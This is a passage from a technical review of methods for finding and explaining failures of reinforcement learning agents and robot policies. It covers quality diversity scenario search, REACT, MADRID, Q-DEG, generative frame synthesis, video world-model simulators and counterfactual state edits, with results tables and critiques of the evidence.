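1. Run a quality diversity search using only the network's predictions, and store the results in a temporary grid.
2. Run a selection of those scenarios in the simulator.
3. Place them in a permanent grid according to their true scores and features.
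4. Retrain the network on all the true results, clear the temporary grid, and start again.

At first the network is often wrong, so the search picks many harmless scenarios. Running them in the simulator produces the data that corrects the network. Its predictions remained inexact, with only 2% to 4% of scenarios belonging in the predicted cell and an average error of 6 to 12 cells. They were still close enough to send the search to different parts of the grid.

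Bhatt and colleagues tested the method on the joystick task and on a longer task in which a person labels three packages while the arm stamps them. The person and the arm can't work on the same package at once, so the arm guesses where the person is heading and picks a different package. The score is the time the pair takes to finish. They searched this longer task with two sets of features. The table shows QD-scores after 10,000 simulated runs. These QD-scores are comparable only within a column.

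| Method | Joystick task | Packages: distance and wrong guesses | Packages: arm's path length and waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 9,647 | 62,377 | 13,856 |
| MAP-Elites | 11,758 | 67,731 | 18,435 |
| CMA-MAE | 17,972 | 87,400 | 15,612 |
| Surrogate, without gradients | 21,043 | 112,962 | 18,734 |
| Surrogate, with gradients | 21,400 | 106,875 | 19,262 |

CMA-MAE combines MAP-Elites with CMA-ES, so it learns which changes tend to improve the grid instead of making random ones. It also gradually raises the score that a new scenario must beat in each cell. *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (Nikolaidis, 2024) gives the example of five scenarios in a row that all score 100 in the same cell. An ordinary grid would count only the first as an improvement, whereas CMA-MAE might count them as improvements of 100, 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25. The search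 therefore explores a promising region for longer before moving on. Raising the threshold gradually also helps when many failures have the same score, as they do whenever the arm runs out of time.

The surrogate methods clearly beat the alternatives in the first two columns, but in the third their lead over MAP-Elites was not statistically significant. They saved time only in the package task, where a run takes a couple of minutes; in the joystick task, training and using the network took more time than it saved. When the search could also vary the person's speed and rationality, CMA-MAE did as well as the better surrogate method and beat the other. Bhatt and colleagues suspect that changes in a person's behavior affect the outcome in ways that are harder to predict. This is a significant limitation of the surrogate methods, since real people vary a lot.

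In the joystick task, the surrogate methods found failures with a nearly perfect user and widely spaced bottles, where MAP-Elites had found none. A reviewer who had only the MAP-Elites grid might have concluded that those conditions were safe.

### Telling wrong guesses from other delays

Nikolaidis uses the package task as a case study. One feature was the highest probability the robot gave to a wrong package during the run. The search therefore had to look for slow runs where the robot guessed correctly as well as ones where it didn't.

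In one slow run, the person moved too fast for the robot to work out where they were going, so the arm headed for the same package. In a subtler case described by Bhatt and colleagues, the person had finished package 1, the arm had finished package 3, and the person was heading for package 2. Suppose the robot estimated a 40% chance of this and a 30% chance for each of the other two packages. If the person were going to package 1 or package 3, the arm's best choice would be package 2, the closest one it had left. Those two possibilities add up to 60%, so the arm went toward package 2 even though it was the person's most likely target. It later had to go all the way back to package 1.

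In another slow run, the robot never assigned a wrong package more than a 30% chance. The arm caused the delay. Moving in a straight line between two parts of the table brought it close to its joint limits, so it had to stop and plan a new route, which better guessing wouldn't have prevented.

Wrong guesses can also be harmless. When Bhatt and colleagues reversed the score to look for good teamwork, they found a run in which the robot assigned an 80% probability to a wrong package, but the pair still finished in 31 seconds. The packages were so close together that the arm could switch between them almost immediately.

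Bhatt and colleagues recreated four scenarios on a real robot arm, with a person copying the simulated person's movements. They didn't run a study in which people acted freely, because the failures are so rare that it would have needed a very large number of participants. The demonstration therefore shows that the failures can happen if someone moves in a certain way, but not how often people move that way.

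The search also found failures that existed only in the simulator. Small errors in the file describing the arm made some positions unreachable in simulation, although the real arm could reach them. The developers were glad to find and fix this bug, but a reviewer who saw a clip of the failure couldn't tell that the real robot didn't have the problem.

### Evolving starting positions with REACT

The searches described so far look for poor performance. *REACT* (Altmann, Davignon and colleagues, 2024) instead looks for a small set of runs that differ from one another, whether or not the agent succeeds. It usually shows reviewers only ten runs, to avoid tiring them.

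REACT changes where the agent starts. It writes each starting position as a string of zeros and ones, then creates new positions by joining parts of two strings or flipping a single digit. The agent runs from each new position, and REACT keeps the ten runs with the highest fitness for the next generation. The search normally lasts 40 generations.

The fitness of a run depends on three measurements:

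- Local diversity, D_l, is the number of different states in the run divided by the number of possible states. A wandering path scores higher than a direct one.
- Certainty, C, is the average probability that the policy gave to the actions it took.
- Global diversity, D_g, is the average distance between the run's path and the most similar path in the set, divided by the largest possible distance between two states.

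The fitness is then

F = D_g + the smallest distance between the run's pair (D_l, C) and the pair of any other run in the set.

For example, a set on an 81-square grid might contain one run, which visits 9 squares with a certainty of 0.95. A new run visits 27 squares with a certainty of 0.65. Their local diversities are 0.11 and 0.33, so the distance between their pairs of local diversity and certainty is √(0.22² + 0.30²), or about 0.37. If the paths are two squares apart on average and the grid's diagonal is 11.3 squares long, D_g is about 0.18 and the new run's fitness is 0.55.

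Altmann and colleagues say they want runs with low certainty, because hesitation may reveal a weakness. But the formula rewards any difference in certainty, so a confident run gets a high fitness if every run already in the set is hesitant.

REACT's first test used an agent that had learned to cross an empty room from one fixed corner. Its training was stopped early, as soon as it could reach the goal reliably. REACT's ten runs covered a wider range of total rewards than ten runs from random positions, and some of REACT's runs never reached the goal. In a room with holes in the floor, the difference was smaller. However, the empty room has only 81 possible starting positions, while 40 generations require about 500 runs. Running the agent once from every position and picking the ten most varied runs would have taken less computation.

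A search makes more sense for their third test, in which a robot arm moved its gripper to a target in 3D space. They compared versions of the agent trained for 100,000, 3 million and 5 million steps. In the usual setup, total reward improved slightly with training, from about −1.8 to −1.6. With random starting positions, rewards showed no informative difference between the versions. With REACT's scenarios, rewards varied more in the later versions and the median got worse, which Altmann and colleagues think could be a sign of overtraining. But REACT chose different scenarios for each version, so the later versions may simply have faced harder ones. Running all three versions on the same scenarios would show whether the later ones really do perform worse.

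In a follow-up, *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Altmann, Davignon and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how well a set of runs represents the policy. Their measure, fidelity, is roughly how far the runs' total rewards are from the set's average, with longer runs counting for more. They compared REACT with random starting positions and with a search that used fidelity as the fitness.

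| Task and training steps | REACT | Search for fidelity | Random starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room, 35,000 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Room with holes, 150,000 | 2.13 | 0.29 | 1.49 |
| Robot arm, 50,000 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Robot arm, 100,000 | 1.37 | 2.49 | 1.68 |
| Robot arm, 150,000 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

REACT beat random starting positions in both rooms and with the least-trained arm, but did worse than them with the other two arms. When each part of the fitness formula was tested separately, global diversity accounted for most of REACT's performance. In the empty room, global diversity alone slightly outperformed the full formula.

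These numbers are weak evidence of how well a viewer would understand the agent. A set of runs with very different rewards gets high fidelity even if the agent nearly always earns the same reward in practice. Oddly, searching for fidelity in the two rooms produced less of it than random choice did, which suggests that this search was a weak method to compare REACT against. Neither paper tested REACT on people. The first leaves out its usefulness to human assessors on the grounds that this depends on the task, and the second uses fidelity as a statistical stand-in. So nobody has shown that ten REACT runs help a viewer predict an agent better than ten random ones.

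### Levels that someone can solve

Game developers have long used programs to generate levels, and a search can use the same methods to test agents. This requires a way to represent a level as numbers, a way to change it, and a check that it can be completed, since failing an impossible level doesn't reveal a weakness in the agent.

Nikolaidis describes a search for Mario levels in which a generative model trained on human-designed levels turned a list of numbers into a complete level. Changing the numbers changed the level while keeping its style. The grid's features were the number of enemies and the number of sky tiles, and the score was the percentage of the level that a planning program could complete. This score steered the search toward solvable levels, but it could not also reward other things, such as how badly a particular agent plays. The search could also use many of its runs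 on impossible levels.

Nikolaidis and colleagues instead repaired the levels for Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare meals together. They used a mixed-integer program, which finds the best solution that obeys strict rules, to make each layout valid with the smallest possible edit. The search could then vary how well the two agents worked together. In one layout, everything they needed was in a narrow corridor next to one agent, and that agent blocked the other's way. Bhatt and colleagues used the same kind of repair for packages that ended up off the table. They also subtracted the size of the repair from the score to keep the search from drifting toward impossible layouts.

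A repaired level obeys the written rules, but it may still be too hard for any player. One solution is to require proof that another player can do better. Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, did this with MADRID, a search for weaknesses in TiZero, a football-playing system that had trained for 45 days. Each level is a list of coordinates for the ball and 20 players, and the search changes it by adding a little random noise to every position. The search groups levels by which of 160 areas of the field contains the ball. Its grid repeats these areas for each of 51 reference players (48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple bots), which makes 8,160 cells.

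A team's result is 1 if it scores first, −1 if its opponent does, and 0 if nobody scores within 128 time steps, compared with 3,000 in a full game. The score of a level is an estimate of regret:

regret = the reference player's result against TiZero − TiZero's result against itself.

If a reference player scores against TiZero from some position, but TiZero can't score against itself from the same position, the regret is 1, which guarantees that a better result was possible. On random levels, average regret was slightly below zero because TiZero is stronger than all of the reference players. But on about 90% of the levels that MADRID found, a reference player did better than TiZero, and on about 70% it scored a goal.

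The clips showed TiZero making recognizable mistakes. It often passed to teammates who were clearly offside and sometimes shot into its own goal. Its defenders tried to block opponents instead of tackling them, so an attacker could walk slowly past three defenders and score. TiZero also shot from narrow angles when it could have moved closer to the center, and held on to the ball when a teammate was in a better position.

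Still, some of the levels may have scored highly by luck. Football in this simulator is partly random, and Samvelyan and colleagues averaged only four repetitions per level. Suppose that, in some level, the reference player and TiZero each have a 50% chance of scoring and never concede. The true regret is zero, but the chance that the reference player scores all four times and TiZero never does is 0.5⁸, or about 0.4%. A search through 1,000 such levels would find about four with a perfect measured regret of 1, and would keep them because it selects the highest scores. Rerunning each level before showing it to a reviewer would remove most of these. MADRID also places the players directly in position, so some of these positions might never arise in a real match.

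It takes less work to check whether the agent itself ever succeeds. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Its method, Q-DEG, varies 25 numbers that set the positions of objects, the camera, the lighting and the colors. It runs the robot four times in each environment and sets the environment's score to zero if all four runs fail. This removes many useless environments. When Zhao and colleagues drew 800 environments evenly from the full range of settings, three models failed some but not all of their runs in an average of 0, 29 and 179 environments, respectively. The models failed consistently in most of the others.

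The check also removes difficult environments that the robot can sometimes handle. If a robot succeeds 10% of the time in an environment, it has about a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of failing four times in a row, so Q-DEG will discard about two-thirds of such environments. Zhao and colleagues accept this because they want successful runs for training. A reviewer deciding whether to approve the robot would probably want to see the environments where it always fails, if a person or another program could do the task there.

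### Who chooses the features

The features determine which differences the search preserves, because each cell keeps only one scenario. If the delivery robot's grid has axes for the number of people in the hallway and the brightness of the lights, a collision with a glass door could be replaced by a slightly worse collision with a cart in the same cell, and the reviewer would never see it. Adding an axis for glass would help, but the grid grows quickly. With 10 intervals per feature, two features produce 100 cells and six produce a million.

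Q-DEG avoids choosing features by hand. It records the activity inside the robot's neural network just before the network produces the first movement of each run, and compresses this into two numbers that serve as the grid's axes. Environments that the network processes differently end up in different cells. Q-DEG found a more visually varied set of environments than CMA-ES, which tended to cluster around a few configurations.

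The variety helped Zhao and colleagues reduce failures. One model succeeded in 98.4% of runs on its standard tasks but in only 38.0% of runs in Q-DEG environments set aside for testing. After they trained it on its own successful runs from the other Q-DEG environments, it succeeded in 95.6% of runs on the standard tasks and 81.8% in the test environments. Training on runs from CMA-ES environments instead raised success in the test environments to only 70.5%.

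Axes like these are hard for a reviewer to interpret, though, because a position on a compressed map of network activity has no obvious meaning, unlike "bottles less than 10 cm apart". The two numbers also capture only about half of the variation in that activity, so environments that the network processes quite differently can fall in the same cell.

Scenes that look different can still make an agent fail for the same reason. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), which generates factory scenes for testing robots, points out that different layouts don't necessarily require different abilities. A robot that can't grip shiny objects, for instance, will fail because of that in many different rooms.

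Fontaine and Nikolaidis recommend starting with a rough set of features, watching the failures, and then adding features based on those failures. They had chosen distance and noise because they expected both to matter, and both did. But their most surprising failure depended on whether one bottle stood directly behind the other, which neither feature measured. They suggest making that alignment a feature in the next search.

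## Synthesizing situations with a generative model

Most of the searches described so far vary a simulator's settings, such as the distance between two bottles, so they can only produce situations that those settings allow. If an agent acts on images, a generative model can produce the images instead. Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) were among the first to try this, in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They trained a network to generate frames from a video game or a driving simulator, then searched for frames that the agent rated as nearly hopeless, very promising or risky.

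The obvious method is to start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the agent responds in the desired way. This works fairly well for image classifiers, but when Rupprecht and colleagues tried it on game-playing agents, it produced patterns that no game would display, even with several standard techniques for keeping the images realistic. The search needs a constraint that limits it to plausible frames.

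### Compressing frames with an autoencoder

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks that learn to compress data and restore it. The encoder turns a picture into a short list of numbers, called a code, and the decoder redraws the picture from the code. Because the code is much shorter than the picture, the networks have to learn what the pictures have in common. For the game Pong, a code has to capture the positions of the ball and the paddles, though its individual numbers are rarely that easy to interpret.

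Rupprecht and colleagues used a variational autoencoder. Its encoder describes a picture by a mean and a spread for each of 100 numbers. Its decoder produces a picture from a code of 100 numbers drawn at random from those distributions. Similar codes therefore tend to produce similar pictures, so a search can move gradually from one picture to another.

They collected 10,000 frames by running the agent with occasional random actions, then trained the autoencoder to minimize the sum of three losses, which are measures of error:

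- The picture loss compares the original frame with the restored one, pixel by pixel, and gives more weight to the pixels that most affect the agent's choice. Without this weighting, the autoencoder tends to leave out the ball in Pong, because the ball covers so few pixels.
- The agent loss compares the agent's outputs, such as its Q-values, on the two frames. It is large if a restored frame looks right to a person but makes the agent respond differently.
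- The code loss keeps the codes close to a standard bell curve, so that a code drawn at random usually decodes to a sensible frame.

The total is the picture loss + 0.001 × the agent loss + 0.0001 × the code loss.

### Moving toward a target

After training, the search leaves the networks alone and changes only x, the means and spreads that determine the code. It tries to minimize an "energy":

E(x) = T(x) + αR(x).

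T is the target, which decreases as the agent's response gets closer to what the user asked for. R is a penalty for codes that are unusual under the bell curve, and α sets the size of the penalty. The program lowers E by gradient descent. It decodes x into a frame, shows the frame to the agent, and calculates how a small change in each number in x would affect E. It then moves all the numbers slightly in the direction that lowers E, and repeats.

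Suppose the user wants frames in which even the agent's best action has a low Q-value. In one frame the best Q-value is 4 and R is 1, while in a stranger frame the best Q-value is 1 and R is 6. With α = 1, the energies are 5 and 7, so the search favors the more ordinary frame, which has the lower energy. With α = 0.2, they are 4.2 and 2.2, so it favors the stranger one.

The main targets are:

| Target | What the search changes | Example of a result |
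|---|---|---|
| Low value | Lowers the Q-value of the best action | A submarine about to lose the game |
| High value | Raises the Q-value of the worst action | A state that looks good whatever the agent does |
| High stakes | Widens the gap between the best and worst actions | A diver near the pipe that refills the air supply |
| One action | Raises the Q-value of that action | An enemy that the agent can avoid by moving left |

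The high-stakes target is almost the same as the importance score in HIGHLIGHTS, but HIGHLIGHTS can only pick frames from a recording. The one difference is that Rupprecht and colleagues replace the maximum with a soft maximum:

Σ q e^(βq) / Σ e^(βq), where the sums run over the Q-values q of all the actions.

This is a weighted average dominated by the highest values. For the delivery robot at the top of the stairs, with Q-values of 9, 8, 7 and −50, the average is about 8.6 when β = 1. A larger β brings it closer to 9. The soft version gives the search a smooth gradient to follow even when the best action changes from one frame to the next.

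The penalty R is similar in purpose to the prior in RoCUS, but it reflects the frames the agent produced in its own runs, not the deployment distribution. RoCUS samples scenarios in proportion to their weight, whereas gradient descent moves toward a local minimum. The resulting images are therefore very weak evidence of how often anything happens.

### Low oxygen and missing pedestrians

In Seaquest, the player controls a submarine that has to surface before its oxygen runs out. For each action, Rupprecht and colleagues generated frames in which an agent gave that action a high Q-value. Many of the frames showed very little oxygen, whichever action they were generated for, even though "up" is the only sensible action in that state. They suspected that the agent hadn't learned to surface, and when they ran it in the real game, suffocation was its main cause of death.

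Rupprecht and colleagues got the right hypothesis from the generated images, but they would also have found the problem by watching ordinary runs, in which the agent kept suffocating. They acknowledge that someone could have found the flaw in the 10,000 training frames, but argue, fairly, that looking at a handful of generated images is much easier.

The driving experiments are more interesting because they exposed a flaw that ordinary runs would have hidden. Rupprecht and colleagues trained an agent to drive fast in a simulated city where pedestrians crossed only at traffic lights or when no car was coming. They then generated frames that the agent rated as low in value. The 16 examples they show include red lights and other cars, but none shows the car about to hit a person. They concluded that the agent probably didn't understand how bad it is to hit someone. When they put the agent in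 a second city, where people crossed while looking at their phones, it ran into pedestrians.

The diagnosis was right, but the images alone couldn't establish it, because it rested on the absence of imminent collisions with pedestrians. That absence could mean the agent was indifferent to pedestrians. But the autoencoder had learned from a city where people rarely stepped in front of cars, so it may have been unable to draw such a scene, or the penalty R may have steered the search away from it. In either case, the images would have shown no imminent collisions even if the agent had assigned them very low value. Chance could also have contributed. If 10% of all low-value images showed a pedestrian in danger, a set of 16 would include none about 18.5% of the time.

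The test in the second city was conclusive because it put pedestrians in front of the car and measured what the car did. An easier check would be to add a pedestrian to a real frame and see whether the agent's value estimate falls. Both checks require someone to notice first that pedestrians are missing, and the people in Huang and colleagues' Pong study weren't good at noticing missing states.

The images themselves showed a flaw in a separate driving agent. When Rupprecht and colleagues searched for frames that would make it brake, most of the frames they found contained cars or people, but one showed an empty road.

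### How far to trust the generated frames

To check the autoencoder, Rupprecht and colleagues had agents play while seeing only restored frames. If the restored frames preserve everything an agent needs, the agent's score shouldn't change. The table shows average scores over 20 games.

| What the agent sees | Pong | Q*bert | Atlantis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original frames | 14 | 64 | 108 |
| Frames from an ordinary variational autoencoder | −8 | 26 | 95 |
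| Frames from one with the weighted picture loss | 4 | 28 | 98 |
| Frames from one with the agent loss as well | 14 | 31 | 109 |

The extra losses fully solved the problem in Pong and Atlantis. In Q*bert, the agent still scored less than half as much as it did on real frames, so if an agent behaves strangely in a generated Q*bert frame, the autoencoder may well be the cause.

They also checked whether the generated driving frames were copies of training frames. In 73% of the generated frames, more than a fifth of the pixels differed noticeably from the most similar training frame. This rules out simple copying, but it's a crude measure of novelty. It can count a frame as new because a building has moved slightly or the image is badly drawn, and it can miss the addition of a small pedestrian, which matters a lot but changes few pixels.

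Even a perfect frame may show a situation the agent could never reach through valid actions, whereas Frost and colleagues' exploring policy guarantees that the agent can reach the situations it finds. The frame also reveals the agent's response at only one moment. The game can't continue from a picture because it depends on things the picture doesn't show, such as hidden timers. Rupprecht and colleagues interpreted the images themselves and didn't run a controlled study to test whether other reviewers would find the same flaws, or find them faster than by watching recordings.

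### Playing an altered scene forward

Newer generative models can predict what happens next in an altered scene. A learned video simulator, usually called a world model, predicts the next camera images from the current ones and the agent's next action. The agent then reacts to the predicted images, and the process repeats. Reviewers can see the consequences of an action, but they still don't learn how likely the starting scene is.

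Waymo (2026), which operates driverless taxis, has built such a simulator on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's model for generating interactive environments. Its engineers can use a text prompt to put an elephant on the road or cover a tropical street in snow. They can also move other vehicles, or replay a recorded drive to see whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. The simulator generates lidar data as well as video. Waymo's announcement includes no figures on how well simulated failures match real ones.

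*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, compares simulated runs with more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots that follow written instructions. The simulator is a version of Veo, a video generator, further trained on robot recordings.

To create an unusual scene, they take an image from the overhead camera and have an image editor add or replace an object. Another version of Veo then generates views of the edited scene from the robot's other three cameras. The policy acts in the generated video for eight seconds, and a person judges whether it succeeded.

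On familiar tasks, the simulator ranked eight versions of the policy accurately. Choromanski and colleagues then made four kinds of change to the scenes and rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that extra toys on the table would hurt performance least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, which is encouraging but based on only four kinds of change.

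The videos also helped explain the failures. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the policy went for a banana instead, and many of its failures with new objects followed the same pattern.

The simulator predicted lower success rates than the robot actually achieved. Some of the simulated failures may come from errors in the video. In one run, an object appeared out of nowhere while the gripper was handling something else.

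Choromanski and colleagues also searched for dangerous behavior. They generated scenes with a hazard and had a language model keep only those in which the danger depended on both the picture and the instruction. In one scene, the robot was told to quickly grab a red block near a person's hand, and it touched the hand. In another, it closed a laptop that had scissors lying on it. When the team recreated these scenes with real props, the robot behaved the same way. This is strong evidence that such a search can find real hazards before anyone gets hurt. But the paper doesn't report how many simulated hazards were false alarms, which a reviewer would need to know before trusting a new simulated hazard.

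*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) compares six versions of a driving policy in a learned simulator and on real vehicles, and reports that the rankings match. The correlation is −0.88 for hazardous lane changes and −0.84 for late braking. The paper doesn't explain the minus signs, which could mean that one measure counts errors and the other scores good driving. Six versions are too few to estimate the correlations precisely.

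### The right ranking for the wrong reasons

A simulator can rank policies correctly and still show reviewers the wrong failures. Suppose one delivery robot drops 30% of its parcels and another drops 10%. A simulator that shows them getting lost on 30% and 10% of their deliveries would still rank them correctly, but an engineer who watched the videos would try to fix the navigation instead of the grip.

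In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested seven video simulators for this problem. Their main comparison uses 20 tasks for a two-armed robot. They compared the video simulators with a conventional physics simulator, so even a perfect match wouldn't prove that the failures occur on a real robot. They ran the physics simulator twice to see how much its results vary by chance.

| Measure | Reference simulator run again | Seven video simulators |
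|---|---|---|
| Average error in how often each type of failure occurs | 6.1 points | 15.9 to 33.5 points |
| Correlation of success rates across policies | 0.94 | −0.31 to 0.60 |
| Correlation of where in the task policies fail | 0.90 | −0.12 to 0.10 |
| Correct direction of change when an object moves | 100% | 49% to 69% |
| Correct direction of change when an object turns | 95% | 26% to 59% |

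The video simulator that best predicted success rates, with a correlation of 0.60, had a correlation of only 0.05 for where the failures happened. In a task of sorting blocks by size, one policy failed while grasping the small block in 66% of the reference runs and failed while placing the block in 16%. In one video simulator, these figures were 6% and 46%.

The last two rows matter most for scenario search because they cover small changes that turn success into failure. Zhang and colleagues found 60 such changes, and the video simulators underestimated the effect in 95.2% of comparisons. For example, turning a bottle by 20 degrees cut one policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven simulators predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points. A search that relied on any of these simulators would have been unlikely to show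 the turned bottle to a reviewer.

### Simulators that leave out the crash

Video simulators often predict safe outcomes where a crash should occur, because most of their training videos end safely. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) reports a test on dashcam footage of 100 real crashes. Each simulator received an image from half a second before the collision and the path the camera car actually took. Two existing simulators, Vista and GEM, showed a collision in only 9% and 12% of cases. In the other videos, the camera car often slowed down instead of following the given path, or the car ahead matched its speed so that the gap never closed, and sometimes the other vehicle vanished.

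This is the missing-pedestrian problem again, but it is more dangerous here because the absence of collisions would make a reckless driver look safe. In 2019, the same absence correctly made the researchers suspicious of the agent.

A new simulator that had also learned from accident videos showed the collision in 86% of cases. On a real test route, the researchers also used each simulator's predictions to choose between braking and driving on at 30 moments when a pedestrian dummy was crossing. The new simulator's predictions led to braking every time, and Vista's only 30% of the time. At 30 moments before the dummy started to cross, the new simulator's predictions led to unnecessary braking three times, and Vista's never did.

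The new simulator also showed collisions in 8% of ordinary clips from the same collection as the crashes, compared with 2% for the older ones. Because crashes are rare, even an 8% false-alarm rate can produce far more false crashes than real ones. Suppose a search covers 100,000 scenes, of which 100 would end in a crash. At these rates, the simulator would show 86 real crashes and about 8,000 false ones, so only about 1% of the crash clips would be real. On footage from another collection, its false-alarm rate was at most 1%. A 1% rate would raise the share of real crashes to about 8%, and reviewers would still have to check most clips some other way before blaming the driver.

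In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found similar optimism in simulators for robot arms. They altered recorded movements that had succeeded, for example by opening the gripper too early, and carried them out to see which failed. On 484 failures in one set of tasks, a model trained only on standard data predicted success about 80% of the time. After further training on altered movements and their true results, the rate fell to 30–43% across four training runs. In tests with a real arm, a similar measure of optimism fell from 27 of 30 failures to 10 of 30.

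Less optimistic predictions aren't always more accurate, though. In one of the four runs, the share of successful movements that the model rated as failures rose from 31% to 38%. On another set of tasks, the model gave almost everything a low rating, so it mistook only 2.5% of failures for successes but 99% of successes for failures.

### Searching inside a video simulator

Even a simulator that can show failures may rarely do so. If a robot drops an open bag of coffee beans, the beans might spill in one generated video and stay in the bag in the next. *StressDream* (Seo, Veer et al., 2026) uses an updated version of the 2019 method to search for a video in which they spill.

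Their simulators are diffusion models, so every video starts as random noise. If the opening scene and the robot's actions stay the same, the noise determines the outcome, so it can play the role of the code x. For driving, it consists of 921,600 numbers. The user describes an outcome in words, such as "a collision occurs," and a model that understands video judges whether it happens. The target is

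ln p(yes) − ln p(no),

where p(yes) and p(no) are the probabilities that the model gives to each answer. The search changes the noise to raise this score. A second term keeps the noise looking random, for example by keeping its overall length close to √921,600, or 960, as it nearly always is for real random noise. Without this term, the search can produce videos that the simulator would practically never generate by itself.

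Seo and colleagues first tested the method on a toy car whose steering randomly reversed a fifth of the time. Because they knew exactly how the car worked, they could calculate which crashes were possible. The full method found most of the possible crashes with few false alarms. Without the second term, it also reported many that couldn't happen.

They then tested it on 100 failed runs of a robot arm. Steered videos showed the failure in 94% of cases, and unsteered ones in 54%. Since every run was a failure, the test doesn't measure how often the search would produce a failure for movements that would have worked. In a few other examples, the search behaved sensibly, producing a spill from an open bag of coffee beans but not from a closed one.

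The robot's actions stay fixed during this search, so it shows what could go wrong with a plan but not how the robot would react once the beans started to spill. The search is also slow, because the simulators take several minutes per video, and it can't produce events the simulator never learned. When Seo and colleagues searched for collisions with the original version of Vista, which had not learned from crash videos, they couldn't produce any. After they trained it on collisions, even its unsteered videos matched the requested crashes better than the original version's steered ones.

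## Editing a state until the agent acts differently

To find out why an agent did one thing rather than another at a particular moment, a program can create a counterfactual state by editing a real state as little as possible until the agent acts differently. Frames generated to match a target can show what the agent rates as hopeless or promising, but they don't explain individual choices.

Suppose the delivery robot takes a long detour instead of driving down the main hallway, where a person is standing next to a parked cart. The robot still takes the detour when the program removes only the cart, but it drives down the hallway when the program removes only the person. The reviewer can then be fairly confident that the robot was avoiding the person.

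In general, suppose the policy π chooses action a in state s, and the reviewer wants to know what would have made it choose a′. The program looks for a state s′ that solves

minimize d(s, s′), provided that π(s′) = a′,

where d is the size of the change. Removing both the person and the cart would also satisfy the condition, but it's a bigger change, and it would leave the reviewer unsure which of them mattered.

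For an agent that acts on images, the distance d can't just add up the pixel changes, because the smallest edit is then often faint noise that people can't see. A useful edit has to be both noticeable and realistic.

### Separating the scene from the agent's choice

Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, produce such edits for agents that play Atari games. Their method builds on an earlier system for editing pictures of flowers, which compressed a picture into a code that kept the flower's shape and background but not its color, so a generator could redraw the same flower in any color. Olson and colleagues treat the agent's choice of action the way the earlier system treated color.

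The encoder compresses a game frame into 16 numbers. A second network, the discriminator, is trained to predict the agent's action probabilities from those numbers, while the encoder is trained to make the discriminator's predictions as uncertain as possible. The numbers therefore describe the scene without revealing what the agent will do. The generator redraws the frame from these numbers and the agent's action probabilities. It has to get information about the action from the probabilities, so changing them changes the picture.

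The simplest edit would set the probability of a′ to 100%, but the agent rarely produces such an extreme output, and the generator tends to draw unrealistic pictures from it. Olson and colleagues instead search for a realistic output. They take the agent's internal activity just before it picks an action and use another autoencoder to compress it into a code w. Starting from the code w₀ for the original frame, they minimize

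‖w − w₀‖² + ln(1 − p(a′ | w)),

where p(a′ | w) is the probability of the requested action. The first term keeps the new code close to the old one, and the second falls as a′ becomes more likely. For example, if a′ has a 5% chance at the start, the total is −0.05. A code 0.5 away that raises the chance to 60% has a total of −0.67. A code 1.5 away that raises it to 90% has a total of −0.05, so the search prefers the smaller change. The program converts the chosen code back into action probabilities, and the generator combines these with the 16 numbers to draw the edited frame.

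Some of the edited frames are easy to interpret. In Seaquest, the submarine would turn around and fire if an enemy appeared on its left. In Q\*bert, where the player changes the color of cubes by hopping on them, the agent would go up and to the left if it had already visited the cube on the upper right. Other frames make no sense, such as one from Seaquest with two player submarines, which never happens in the game. When 30 people rated how real the frames looked on a scale from 1 to 6, real frames averaged 4.97 and edited ones 4.00. Frames from a stripped-down version of the method averaged 1.93.

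### Finding the agent that couldn't see its own ship

To test whether the edits help people, Olson and colleagues ran the Space Invaders experiment mentioned earlier. They trained one agent normally and another with the player's ship masked from its view of the screen. They had first tried other flaws, but these were too obvious or had no effect. An agent that couldn't see half of the screen played only in the other half, and one that couldn't see bullets spent most of its time hiding. The agent that couldn't see its ship scored about as well as the normal one, and its flaw was hard to spot by watching.

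Sixty people who weren't experts in machine learning played the game for five minutes, watched a video of each agent, and said which one they thought was malfunctioning. They then looked at ten frames from each agent's game. Each frame appeared next to a second one in which the agent would supposedly act differently, with the differences highlighted. For each pair, they marked which objects the agent seemed to pay attention to. Finally, they saw a chart of their own answers and judged the agents again.

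Half of the participants saw an edited second frame, and the other half saw a real one, chosen from 25 million recorded frames because the agent's internal activity was similar to that in the first frame but its action was different.

| Result | Edited frames (30 people) | Nearest real frames (30 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the flawed agent after the videos | 57% | 63% |
| Picked the flawed agent after the explanations | 90% | 47% |
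| Named the specific flaw after the explanations | 60% | 17% |

Nobody in either group had named the flaw after watching the videos. Someone guessing at random would pick the right agent and the right one of four objects 12.5% of the time, so the real-frame group's 17% is barely better than guessing. That group's drop from 63% to 47% was not statistically significant. Its share of wrong answers stayed at 30%, while the share who couldn't tell rose from 7% to 23%, so the real frames seem to have made people less sure rather than misled them.

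The real frames did worse because they differed from the original in too many ways. Even among 25 million frames, the closest match sometimes had many more or fewer enemies, or came from the start of a new game. The ship was also often in a different place, which hid the flaw, whereas the ship never moved in the edited frames for the flawed agent.

The comparison with real frames also shows that a second try alone doesn't explain why people improved. But the study covers only one flaw in one game, and this method is especially good at exposing that flaw because a reviewer only has to notice that one object never changes.

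### Translating a picture from one action to another

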